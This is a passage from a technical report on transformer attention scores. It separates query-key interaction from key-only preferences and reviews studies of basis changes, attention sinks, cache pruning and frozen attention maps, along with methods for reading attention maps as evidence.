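Sui and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The queries are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the keys are the same three points. Let S multiply the first entry of each query by t and the second by 1/t, so that the keys change in the opposite way:

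| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (t, 0), (0, 1/t) |
| Keys | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1/t, 0), (0, t) |

The second query and second key still have a dot product of 1, as do the third query and third key, and all other query-key dot products are still 0. Sui and colleagues measure size by multiplying the radius of the smallest circle around the queries by the radius of the smallest circle around the keys. Without a scaling factor on the scores, this product is (t² + 1/t²)/4, which is 0.5 for t = 1 and about 25 for t = 10. It grows without limit as t increases, although the attention weights stay the same.

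The principal components of the keys can also change when the scores do not. In another of their examples, the keys are (−4/3, 0), (2/3, −1/2) and (2/3, 1/2), and the first axis accounts for 84% of their variance. Multiplying the first entry of every query by 4 and dividing the first entry of every key by 4 doesn't change the scores, but it reduces the first axis's share to 25%. A researcher who kept only the top principal component of the keys would therefore keep the first axis before the rescaling and the second axis after it.

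Even a change of scale can affect which heads are removed to shrink a model. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied the query matrices of some heads by a number c and divided their key matrices by c. This divides the gradient for the queries by c and multiplies that for the keys by c. Some methods for shrinking a model remove the heads with the smallest gradients, so Kim compared the rankings of heads before and after the rescaling. In 66 tests on models for language tasks, the median overlap between the top three heads was one in three. In the most extreme case, two versions of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative made identical predictions. Kim then removed 22 heads from each, 18 of them the same. Afterward, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

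### What a change of basis leaves alone

A change of basis S for queries and keys does not affect any quantity that we can compute from the scores, including C and every log odds ratio. It also leaves the product W_qᵀW_k unchanged, because S cancels inside it. The feature-pair contributions of the previous section are therefore unchanged too, since they use queries and keys only through that product. Kamath and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of the product are mostly positive in the heads that attend when colour and fruit fit together, and mostly negative in the heads that attend when they clash. This finding does not depend on the basis chosen for queries and keys.

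The singular values of C can also be identified. In the example with t, they are 1 and 1/3 for every t. In the running example, the only nonzero singular value is 1, and its component contrasts queries 1 and 3 on keys 1 and 3. For a given text, the singular components of C are a better choice than the principal components of the keys, because they rank directions by how much interaction those directions produce. However, they depend on the reference distribution, since C does.

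W_qᵀW_k also has singular values, but they describe a head's response to all possible vectors. The matrix's largest singular component may act on a direction that every key in the text shares, and so produce only row constants.

Sui and colleagues also show how to repair the size measure by taking its smallest value over all changes of basis. This minimum depends only on C. A log odds ratio is the dot product of a difference between two queries and a difference between two keys, and neither difference can be longer than the diameter of its circle. The product of the radii is therefore at least a quarter of the largest log odds ratio. In the example with t, the largest log odds ratio is 2, so the measure is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 when t = 1.

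Some architectures allow fewer changes of basis. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete description of the allowed changes for standard transformers, including those with rotary encoding. In a rotary head, a change built into the matrices works only if applying S before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. If each pair of entries rotates at its own speed, S can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For d = 64, that leaves 64 free numbers (32 angles and 32 scales) instead of 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates a model's internal vectors to make them easier to store with few bits, does not apply this method to queries and keys because there are too few angles to help much.

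The stretch by t and 1/t is impossible in a rotary head with only two entries, because it would treat the two entries of one pair differently. In a head with four entries, it is possible if the two directions lie in different pairs. Rotary encoding doesn't make the lengths of queries and keys meaningful. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirms that multiplying all queries by c and dividing all keys by c still leaves the scores unchanged. However, the product W_qᵀW_k no longer determines the scores by itself. The score for a query at position i and a key at position j depends on W_qᵀR(j − i)W_k, so there is one matrix for each distance, and the allowed changes leave all of these matrices the same.

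Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys. All heads in a group must then use the same S, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves for rotations in heads without rotary encoding. With 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys, there are 8 free choices of basis instead of 32. This makes some comparisons between heads possible. If two heads in the same group have parallel queries for some token, the queries stay parallel under every allowed change. If the heads have separate keys, one could rotate the queries and keys of just one head without changing what the model does, so whether their queries are parallel doesn't matter to the model's behavior.

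## How much of trained attention is interaction

In the running example, interaction makes up about 5% of the squared row-centred scores, and the key-only term makes up the rest. Anyone with access to a trained model could calculate interaction's share for each head, but none of the studies below reports it for a current language model, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers have described the scores and weights of trained heads, or tried to predict them without the query. Others have removed or frozen part of the attention and measured how much worse the model performed.

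### One map for all queries in vision models

In *GCNet*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2019) added one non-local block to a network that finds objects in photographs, and plotted the block's attention maps. A non-local block is the attention layer for image models that Yin and colleagues later split into two parts. In each image, query pixels in very different places had almost the same map.

They then measured how much the vectors for different query pixels differed, using the distance (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs of query pixels. In the most widely used version of the block, the input vectors were 0.402 apart, but the attention maps were only 0.020 apart and the outputs 0.012. In a network that recognises actions in videos, the maps were 0.004 apart. The maps differed more in a version without learned query and key matrices, where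 they were 0.177 apart on photographs.

A small distance between maps doesn't imply a small interaction. By the same measure, the three rows of weights in the running example are about 0.001 apart, even though queries 1 and 3 have a log odds ratio of 2 on keys 1 and 3. Key 1 has most of the weight in every row, so differences among the other keys hardly affect the angle.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Cao and colleagues trained networks in which all queries share one map, so that the scores contain only a key-only term:

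| Task | No attention block | Standard block | Shared map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects (COCO) | 37.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 76.88 | 77.20 | 77.28 |
| Recognising actions (Kinetics) | 74.94 | 75.95 | 75.76 |

The shared map preserved most or all of the benefit. In a later version of the block, replacing the learned key-only weights with a plain average over all pixels lowered the object detection score only from 39.4 to 39.1.

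These networks consist mainly of convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels without attention. In a standard language model, only attention moves information between tokens, so the result may not hold there.

### Singular components in language models

In the LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee measured, the first token's high scores are a sign of a key-only term. The fainter vertical stripes in a plot of the scores are another sign, and Lee attributes them to keys that score high or low for all queries.

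Lee also found that a few singular components account for most of the variance in row-centred scores. The 20 largest account for 98% of it in texts of 256 tokens and 96% in texts of 512 to 1,024 tokens. In a companion paper, Lee compared the scores with the learned matrix W_qᵀW_k in five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 2 to 11 components accounted for 90% of the variance in the median head's scores, compared with 38 to 75 for the learned matrix. Lee concludes that the simplicity comes from the text, not the parameters.

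Row centring keeps the key-only term, so these components mix it with interaction. A table containing just the key-only term has the same row for every query, so its rank is one. A head could need few components because its interaction is simple, or because one large key-only term outweighs a complicated interaction.

Lee's numbers do set an upper limit on the key-only share. The largest singular component is the best rank-one approximation to the table, so it accounts for at least as much variance as the key-only term. In the running example, the largest component accounts for 98.7% and the key-only term for 94.7%. In Lee's data, the largest component accounts for 72% of the variance in the median head of GPT-2, and 41% to 46% in the median heads of LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. Interaction must therefore account for at least 28% in the median GPT-2 head and at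 least 54% to 59% in the median heads of the other four models.

These minimum values apply to the full square of scores, including the masked cells that the models never use, so the share on the visible cells could be lower. They also include interaction that comes only from position. The newer models use rotary encoding, which can produce this interaction even when every token is the same.

Sui and colleagues come closer to measuring interaction, because their theory uses double-centred scores. However, their measurements on trained heads concern the rank needed to approximate the table of attention weights. Without interaction, all rows would be identical and rank one would be enough. For blocks of 128 queries and 128 keys from GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, they typically found approximations of rank 5 or 6 in which the errors in each row added up to at most 0.25. For BERT and two image models, they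 typically needed a rank of about 18 to 22. These ranks are upper limits, since a lower-rank approximation might exist, and they measure how much the rows vary, not the share of interaction.

### Why a small share can matter

Even an exact share of variance would be hard to interpret. For example, a head might have 100 keys, two of which stand for the answers "yes" and "no". The scores of these two keys each average 0 across queries. Of the other 98 keys, 49 have a score of −10 for every query and 49 have a score of −30. Half of the queries raise the score of "yes" by 1 and lower the score of "no" by 1, and the other half do the opposite.

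Interaction makes up 0.02% of the squared row-centred scores in this head. Yet each query puts 88% of its weight on one answer and 12% on the other, and the interaction alone determines which answer gets the 88%. The variance in the scores comes almost entirely from differences between keys that get practically no weight. A large interaction among the keys at −30 would raise interaction's share without noticeably changing the weights.

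In a milder case, Lee kept only the 20 largest components, and the approximation lost 1% to 4% of the variance in the median head. The absolute changes in a row's attention weights typically added up to 0.18 to 0.29, so 9% to 15% of the weight moved to different keys. In the worst rows, 26% to 42% typically moved. A description that captures 96% of the variance can still get a considerable part of the attention wrong.

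### Predicting a key's importance without the query

To save memory, some methods discard cached keys and values that will probably get little attention from later queries. They have to evaluate each key before those queries exist, so they can only use what the queries are likely to have in common.

Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, collected queries from many texts and found that, in each head, their average lies almost entirely along one direction. A key's average score is therefore roughly proportional to its dot product with that direction. This average score is the key-only term μ_q·k_j from Yin and colleagues' derivation, except that the mean query is taken over many texts instead of one. The direction hardly changed with a different dataset, so they compute it once per head.

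Their method keeps the keys with the largest dot products along this direction. It found a fact hidden in a long text with 99% accuracy, using a cache 32 times smaller than normal. With a cache 64 times smaller, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 91%, although they left the first two layers uncompressed in this test. In most heads, the keys point away from the average query, so longer keys tend to have lower scores. This explains why an earlier method that kept the shortest keys worked at all.

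Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, also take into account how much the queries vary. They treat future queries as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The expected exponential of the score for key k is then

exp(μ·k/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d)).

The first term in the exponent is the key's average score, and the second is half the variance of its score across queries. Suppose one key scores 1 for every query, while another has an average score of 0 and a variance of 4. The expected exponentials are about 2.7 for the first key and 7.4 for the second. The method would favour the second key, because its score is likely to be very high for some queries. A key's importance therefore depends partly on how much its score varies between queries, even though the calculation doesn't use any particular future query.

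Devoto and colleagues multiply the resulting weight by the length of the value vector and discard the lowest-ranked entries. They tested Qwen3-8B on Ruler, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, with texts of about 4,000 tokens:

| Share of entries discarded | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Attention | 95.3 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 65.4 |
| SnapKV (ranks keys by recent queries) | 95.3 | 55.7 | 33.1 | 19.2 |

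The text was compressed before the model saw the question, which puts SnapKV at a disadvantage because it normally uses the queries from the question.

Both methods show that much of a key's average importance is predictable without the actual query. They don't show that the query is unimportant, because the model still computes ordinary attention over the keys that remain. To answer a question about one of 20 remaining facts, the model needs an interaction between the query and the keys to pick out that fact.

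Lee argues that no fixed projection can compress a head's scores well, because the important directions change from text to text. This is compatible with *Q-Filters*, because one fixed direction can be enough to rank keys by their average score even if reproducing the full table of scores takes many directions that depend on the text.

### Attention sinks

The first token is often the easiest key to predict, since many heads use it as a sink. The usual explanation is that sinks take up surplus weight when a head has nothing useful to add, and the changes to the normalisation described earlier support this. Adding 1 to the denominator or adding an output gate removed most of the attention to the first token. If sinks were just a side effect of the first token's position, giving heads another way to contribute little should not have removed so much of that attention.

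*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reviews several findings about how a model makes the sink's score so high. Sun and colleagues (2024) reported "massive activations", a few extremely large entries in a model's internal vectors that hardly change with the context and act more like a bias than like information about a token. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) and Franco and Crovella (2025) linked such outliers to heads that use sinks to do nothing. For GPT-2, the evidence discussed earlier also points to the query bias and the unusual normalisation of the first position. All these accounts involve something that is nearly the same for every text, which fits a large key-only term.

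But a key-only sink could not turn off a head just for the queries where the head has nothing to add. Without interaction, all queries that can attend to the same keys have the same weights, so they all put the same share on the sink. For that share to differ between them, the sink's score relative to the other keys must depend on the query. In the running example, key 1 has a weight of 0.954 for query 1 and 0.821 for query 3, which leaves 0.046 and 0.179 for the other keys. If key 1's value vector were zero, the other keys would have almost four times as much total weight in the output for query 3 as for query 1. Key 1's column looks dark in both rows of the heatmap, even though the interaction has a large effect on the head's output.

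### Training with only one part of the scores

To test how much a model needs each part of its attention scores, Yin and colleagues trained image models with one part removed. Descriptions of trained heads can't show this. The task was to label every pixel of a street scene with a category, such as road or car. They measured how much of the attention fell on pixels in the query's own category and how much fell near the boundaries between regions. For the standard block, they split the scores after training and applied a separate softmax to each part.

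| Block | Interaction: weight on same category | Key-only: weight on boundaries | Accuracy (mean overlap, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 75.8 |
| Standard | 0.318 | 0.172 | 78.5 |
| Interaction only | 0.635 | | 77.5 |
| Key-only term only | | 0.460 | 79.3 |
| Both, separated | 0.759 | 0.696 | 80.5 |

Random maps would give 0.259 for the same category and about 0.135 for boundaries. Each part learned a clear pattern when trained alone, but both were much closer to random inside the standard block. The standard block also did worse than the key-only variant. It could have approximated that variant by giving every pixel nearly the same query, but training evidently did not find that solution.

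Yin and colleagues blame the way the softmax combines the two parts. Adding scores before the softmax multiplies their effects on the weights, so if either part makes a weight very small, the other part gets almost no gradient there. For example, a key-only term that concentrates attention on boundaries makes it hard to learn interactions with pixels elsewhere. This agrees with the earlier derivative of the loss, where each score's derivative is proportional to its weight.

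The separated block applies one softmax to the interaction and another to the key-only term, then adds the results, so the weights in a row sum to two. It also uses separate learned parameters for the key-only term. Adding the two sets of weights alone raised accuracy from 78.5 to 79.2, using separate parameters alone raised it to 79.0, and making both changes raised it to 80.5.

The variants' ranking depends on the task. For finding objects, the key-only variant again beat the standard block, scoring 40.1 against 39.6, and interaction alone scored 39.8. For recognising actions, the key-only variant scored 75.76, slightly below the standard block at 75.95 and interaction alone at 76.01. The separated block was best on all three tasks. Weak interaction in a standard trained head may therefore reflect difficulties in training, and doesn't prove that interaction is useless for the task.

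Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Spatial Attention Mechanisms in Deep Networks*, included machine translation as well as images. They used a form of attention whose score is a sum of four terms: query content with key content, query content with relative position, key content alone, and relative position alone. They trained networks with all 16 combinations. Some of the results for self-attention, in which queries and keys come from the same text or image, were:

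| Terms in the score | Finding objects | Labelling pixels | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-attention | 36.4 | 71.9 | 20.9 |
| All four | 38.8 | 76.7 | 27.7 |
| All except query content with key content | 38.8 | 76.6 | 27.6 |
| Only query content with relative position | 38.6 | 76.3 | 27.4 |

Removing the comparison of query content with key content barely lowered BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a human. In the attention from the translation to the source sentence, however, removing this term noticeably lowered accuracy, and using it alone worked almost as well as using all four terms. Zhu and colleagues explain that translation requires matching words between two sentences.

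The self-attention experiment shows that these networks could do without one kind of interaction after retraining when other kinds were available, not that they could do without interaction altogether. Query content with relative position is also interaction, since it lets different words attend in different directions. Relative position alone usually contributes interaction too, unless a causal mask and a linear penalty on distance turn it into a key-only term.

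### Freezing the attention map

Freezing a head's attention weights in a trained model shows how much that model relies on adapting them to the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's attention map with its average over many texts, left the model's other parameters unchanged, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors.

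Replacing every map lowered performance on six language tasks by 8% on average. In almost all cases, replacing only half of the maps had little effect. Models that performed better in their original form lost more. The average also hides large differences between tasks, as the results for RoBERTa-base show:

| Task | Original maps | Average maps | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of each word | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
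| Names of people and places | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Recognising names depended heavily on attention but hardly at all on adapting it to the text. Judging grammar depended on both. The models also did much worse at predicting hidden words, the task they were trained on. Hassid and colleagues suspect this is because the models are so specialised in that task that they adapt badly to any change.

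The average maps still contain a lot of interaction. About 90% of them have a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, so different queries favour different keys. About 40% put most of their weight on special tokens that mark the start or end of the input, much like sinks. Freezing also removes key-only terms that depend on the words, such as a preference for nouns wherever they appear. The 8% drop therefore measures the value of adapting attention to the text, not the value of interaction.

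More recent experiments apply the same idea to models that generate text. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) describes language models that compute their queries and keys from a fixed sequence, either random vectors or the first 2,048 tokens of a collection of web pages. The attention maps are then the same for every input, and only the values depend on the text. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) compares fixed random attention with ordinary attention and attributes most of the difference in performance to the lack of induction heads in the fixed version. The position an induction head attends to depends on where the current token appeared earlier in the text, so a fixed map cannot replace it.

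Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, froze only some heads and did so halfway through training, which gave the rest of the model time to adapt. They chose the heads whose weights varied least between texts. For each one, they replaced the scores with

α(j) + ρ(i − j),

where α depends on the key's position and ρ on its distance from the query. Using the terms of this report's decomposition, α is key-only and ρ is generally interaction, but neither depends on the words.

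In a model with 124 million parameters, freezing 36 of the 144 heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, by 0.77%. Freezing the same share of heads in a model with a billion parameters raised it by 0.51%. These are increases in loss of only about 0.008 and 0.005 nats per token. Choosing the frozen heads at random, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model. Continuing to train α and ρ instead of freezing them made almost no difference.

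The frozen heads were mostly in the earlier layers and spread their attention widely. They put 19.0% of their weight on the most recent 64 tokens, while other heads in the same layers put 40.7% there. They resemble the heads in GPT-2's first layer that compute something close to a running average of the text.

The drop in performance may be small because a fixed pattern is a good substitute for the head's usual attention, or because the head contributed little to begin with. Li and colleagues compared freezing heads with removing the same heads. With the same amount of training text, freezing gave lower perplexity, so the fixed patterns were useful. But removing a different set of heads, chosen because they affected the loss least, gave lower perplexity than freezing did. Some heads therefore contribute very little whether or not their attention adapts to the text. The experiment also left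 three quarters of the heads unfrozen, including those whose attention varies most.

### Interaction between words and interaction within a text

Adler and colleagues average a head's attention over a large collection of texts, separately for each pair of query and key token types. These averages can still link "Einstein" to "Albert" more strongly than to other words, so they keep interaction between token types. They lose whatever is specific to one text, such as which of several people a question refers to.

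Researchers replaced every head in Pythia models with its average at different stages of training, using versions with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text practically unchanged. A gap in loss between the original and modified models opened around the time induction heads formed, and it then widened. Attention that depends on the particular text therefore becomes important only after the model has learned typical relations between words. Heads that other researchers had linked to learning from examples in the prompt were among those that departed most from their averages.

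A theoretical result suggests that looking up information in a text needs this kind of interaction. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) considers a list of 2^m keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, followed by a query that asks for one of the values. A single attention head can solve this task with vectors of width m + 2, which is 12 for a list of 1,024 keys, by giving a high score to the key that matches the query. If every query must use the same uniform average of the list, that average has to preserve the answers to all 2^m questions, and the required width grows exponentially with m.

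The experiments remove different parts of attention, so their results can't be combined into one estimate:

| Experiment | What remains | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared map (Cao and colleagues) | key-only terms, which can vary between images | all interaction |
| No comparison of contents (Zhu and colleagues) | key-only terms, interaction that involves position | direct comparison of query and key content |
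| Frozen maps (Hassid and colleagues, Li and colleagues) | patterns of position, including interaction | everything that depends on the words, including key-only terms |
| Averages by token type (Adler and colleagues) | average relations between token types | everything specific to one text |

Only the shared map removes interaction and nothing else, and Cao and colleagues tested it on images. The equivalent test for a language model would give every query the base weights of its own text, rescaled to the keys it can attend to. Comparing the loss before and after would show how much the trained model relies on interaction, including interaction that comes from position.

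## Reading an attention map as evidence

Suppose an attention map shows that "She" gives "Mary" a weight of 0.40 and "the" a weight of 0.10. A researcher could draw five conclusions from this, each needing more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "She" gives "Mary" much weight | one weight |
| "She" favours "Mary" over "the" | two weights in the same row |
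| "She" favours "Mary" over "the" more than other queries do | the same two weights for the other queries |
| The words cause this preference, not their positions | other texts, or a test that changes the words and keeps the positions |
| The preference affects the model's output | a test that changes the weights and measures the output |

The map supports the first two claims, since 0.40 is large and four times 0.10. Suppose that "quickly", later in the text, gives "Mary" 0.32 and "the" 0.08. Its ratio is also 4, so the log odds ratio is zero. A preference for "Mary" that both queries share then explains the weights as well as an interaction between "She" and "Mary" does, even though a pronoun and a name are the kind of pair a linguist would look for. If "quickly" instead gave "Mary" 0.10 and "the" 0.20, while the weight from "She" to "Mary" was still 0.40, its ratio would be 0.5. The odds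 ratio would then be 8 and its logarithm about 2.08, which shows interaction.

The difference between 0.40 and 0.32 isn't evidence of interaction either. In a causal model, "quickly" can attend to more keys because it comes later. If the extra keys receive 20% of its weight, each earlier key gets 80% of the weight it has in the row of "She", which gives 0.32 and 0.08.

A log odds ratio of zero describes only the two queries and two keys used to calculate it. To support a claim about other queries, we can calculate the ratio of the attention weight on "Mary" to the weight on "the" for every query that can attend to both words, and check whether the ratio for "She" is unusual.

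Even then, the preference might come from distance. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, had to account for distance when they tested whether attention separates two objects of the same kind, such as two zebras, in image models that use square patches of a picture as tokens. Patches of one zebra are usually close together, and on one collection of photographs, distance alone separated same-object from different-object pairs of patches with a score of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They therefore compared equal numbers of both kinds of pair at every distance and direction, which reduced the score for distance to chance. Attention weights in a selected head of DINOv2 still scored 0.795 on photographs not used to choose the head. A study of pronouns could likewise compare pronoun-name pairs with other pairs of words the same distance apart.

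### Stripes, diagonals, blocks and single bright cells

A vertical stripe is evidence for a key-only preference, because many queries favour the same key. With a causal mask, the stripe should fade towards the bottom of the map as later queries divide their weight among more keys. But a stripe doesn't rule out interaction, because small differences within a sink's column can matter a lot for the other keys.

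Removing the stripe's column and rescaling each row makes the rest easier to see without changing any ratio between the remaining keys. It can also reverse a conclusion. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, give an example with three rows, in which the first key is a sink:

| | Sink | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
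| Row q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Row r | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The cosine similarity is 0.996 between p and r but only 0.969 between p and q, so p looks more like r. Without the sink, p and q are identical, because both divide the rest of their weight 4 to 1. Papamichalis and Ruane compared heads in ten trained models and found that dropping the sink changed which of two heads was more similar to a third in 17% to 47% of comparisons. They summarised each head by the geometric mean of its rows over queries and texts. For one text, this mean gives the head's base weights, so they mainly compared key-only preferences.

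They recommend measuring the distance between row-centred log weights instead. For two queries i and k in the same head, this distance is

√(Σ_j (C_ij − C_kj)²),

because the key-only terms cancel when we subtract one row from the other. It is therefore a useful measure of how differently two queries attend, provided that we calculate it on keys that both can attend to.

In a model without a causal mask, a diagonal band is evidence of interaction between tokens, because different queries give the most weight to different keys. With a causal mask, a key-only bonus for later positions can produce the same band. Later queries can help to distinguish these two causes. Suppose query 5 gives key 4 twice as much weight as key 3. If the cause is a key-only bonus, queries 6, 7 and 8 will also give key 4 twice as much weight as key 3. If the head attends to the previous token, the ratio will be lower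 for those queries.

Blocks appear when the words of a sentence attend mostly to each other. Without a mask, these blocks show interaction. With a causal mask and only two sentences, high base weights in the second sentence would look the same, because no query in the first sentence can attend to the second. A third sentence can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the last word of the second sentence puts nine times as much weight on that sentence as on the first. If base weights are the cause, words in the third sentence will also put nine times as much weight on the second sentence as on the first. An even split would show interaction, although that interaction could still come from the distance between words.

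A single bright cell is good evidence of interaction if other queries can attend to the same key and give it much less weight relative to the same alternatives. The last cell of a causal map can't meet this condition, because only the last query can attend to the last key.

Two tokens can be related even if the cell between them is dim. Sabri and colleagues found that patches of the same object often attend to the same region of the image. In nearly every model and dataset they tested, comparing the full rows of two patches was a better way to tell whether they belonged to the same object than using the attention weights between them.

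### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing raw scores across rows | adding a constant to one row changes the ranking but not the map | centre each row |
| Comparing weights across rows of different length | weights fall steadily down a column while ratios between keys stay the same | compare ratios, or rescale to keys that both rows share |
| Taking logs of weights that have rounded to zero | infinite values, or many identical extreme ones | record the scores before the softmax |
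| Dismissing an interaction because its weight is small | a pale cell has several times as much weight, relative to other keys, as in other rows | calculate the log odds ratio, then test the effect on the output |

Row length alone can greatly change attention weights. A head that attends evenly to all available keys gives each one a weight of 0.1 in row 10 and 0.01 in row 100.

When only rounded weights are available, researchers often replace zeros with a small number. Papamichalis and Ruane use 10^-6 and repeat the analysis with 10^-5 and 10^-7, which is a sensible check. Each factor of ten changes the logarithm of the replaced weight by 2.3, more than the log odds ratio of 2.08 in the "Mary" example. Masked cells shouldn't get a replacement value, since the query can't attend to those keys.

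An interaction with a small weight can be as strong as one with a large weight. If the weights on "Mary" and "the" were 0.04 and 0.01 in the row for "She", and 0.01 and 0.02 in the row for "quickly", the odds ratio would still be 8. The small weight might also matter for the output, because the head multiplies it by a value vector. A weight of 0.04 on a value vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.40 on one of length 5.

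Row constants can also distort automatic explanations. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, study layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a model's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. One version's rule for the softmax multiplies by the raw score:

relevance of S_ij = S_ij (R_ij − A_ij Σ_l R_il),

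where R_ij is the relevance that has reached the weight A_ij. Take two keys with scores of 1 and 0, which have weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and suppose R is 1 for the first key and 0 for the second. The rule assigns the scores relevances of 0.269 and 0. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the relevances become 2.96 and −2.69. The second key has gone from irrelevant to strongly negative because of a number that has no effect on the model.

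You et al. found that a version of LRP that bypasses the softmax agreed better with the effect of removing words from BERT's input. They attribute this to other errors in the softmax rule, but the rule's dependence on row constants may also contribute.

### Changing the queries

Someone with access to the model can test for interaction directly. In a head without rotary encoding, replacing every query with the mean query gives exactly the base weights, rescaled so that each row sums to one over the keys that the mask allows. Any difference between this map and the original comes from interaction.

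Swapping two queries tests whether a particular pair of tokens interacts. If "She" gets the query of "quickly" and the keys stay the same, the ratio of the weight on "Mary" to the weight on "the" in its row stays at 4 in the first version of the example and falls to 0.5 in the second. A key-only term can't cause this fall, because the keys haven't changed. Without a mask, the swap exchanges two rows of the map, so we could predict the new weights from the original map. We learn something new by running the rest of the model on the swapped weights.

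Sabri and colleagues swapped only part of a query. In the DINOv2 head they studied, they averaged the keys at each position over many images and approximated these averages by a quadratic function of the position's row and column. This function has six terms. The constant term adds the same amount to every one of the query's scores, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves five numbers that describe where in the image a query tends to attend.

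They then used 215 photographs that each showed several people. In each, they made the smallest change to the query of a patch on person A that gave it the five numbers of a patch on person B. Attention shifted from A towards B. Any large enough change to a query might disturb its attention, so as a control they changed the query by the same amount in random directions that left the five numbers unchanged. Attention largely stayed on A. The swap also reversed the selected head's preference in six of seven other models of the same size.

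A query swap doesn't always separate words from positions. In GPT-2, the query contains information about both, so a swap changes both. Replacing a word in the text keeps the positions fixed, as when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". But a new word also changes what earlier layers write to later positions.

With rotary encoding, replacing the queries with their mean can have different effects before and after the rotation. In the earlier example, the head has queries and keys with two entries, rotates them by 60 degrees per token, and has the same query and key at every position. In a text of six tokens, the queries are equal before the rotation, so replacing them with their mean changes nothing and the band of nearby weights remains. After the rotation, the six queries point in directions 60 degrees apart, so their mean is zero. Replacing them with this mean makes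 every query attend equally to all its available keys.

Both results are correct. The first shows that the band doesn't depend on the queries' words, and the second shows that no key is favoured by all queries. In general, using the mean before the rotation leaves terms that depend on the key and the distance. Only using the mean after the rotation leaves a map that depends on the key alone.

The same applies to swaps. Suppose a head attends to the previous token, and a swap moves a query from position 5 to position 9. The query then attends to position 8 if the swap happens before the rotation, but still to position 4 if it happens after. DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, and Sabri and colleagues record its queries and keys after the rotation, so their measurements on that model include the rotation's effect.

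### Measuring the effect on the output

Moving 0.1 of the weight in a row from "the" to "Mary" changes the head's output by

0.1 (v_Mary − v_the),

where v_Mary and v_the are the two value vectors. If they are equal, the move has no effect, however clear the interaction is. If they differ, later layers may still ignore or offset the change.

We can measure the effect on the model's predictions by overwriting a row of attention weights, running the rest of the model normally and comparing the predictions with the originals. Replacing the row with the weights from the mean query shows how much the output depends on interaction, while using the weights from a swapped query shows the effect of one query's preferences. A useful control for either test is a change of similar size that doesn't alter the preference being tested.

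It is also worth checking that the intervention changed the weights as intended, because otherwise an unchanged output could mean that the intervention failed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) verifies that its intervention in language models moves 16% to 24% of the attention weight before testing whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

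Changes of similar size in the weights can have very different effects. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injects a concept into a model's internal vectors and measures how often the model reports the correct position. The injection changes the scores partly through the keys and partly through the query. Over the full context, removing either part changed the attention weights by comparable amounts. But removing the key part lowered accuracy by 4 to 25 percentage points on one set of concepts, while removing the query part lowered it by only 0.6 to 4.7 points. (The key part isn't a key-only term, because it includes the dot product with a particular query.)

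Average attention weights are also a poor guide to a head's importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which heads with high weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

An effect on one head may also disappear later in the model. After Sabri and colleagues redirected a head's attention from person A to person B, later heads still favored A. Their swap therefore shows what controls that head's attention, but not that the model as a whole confused the two people.

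Removing a word from the text, known as leave-one-out, measures how much the prediction depends on that word through all heads and layers together. Removing "Mary" may therefore change the prediction even if the edge from "She" to "Mary" in one head contributed nothing.

### Different weights with the same output

Even without rounding, a head's output doesn't always determine its weights. Suppose three keys have scalar values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The middle value is the average of the other two, so moving weight from the middle key to the other two in equal amounts, or back again, doesn't change the output.

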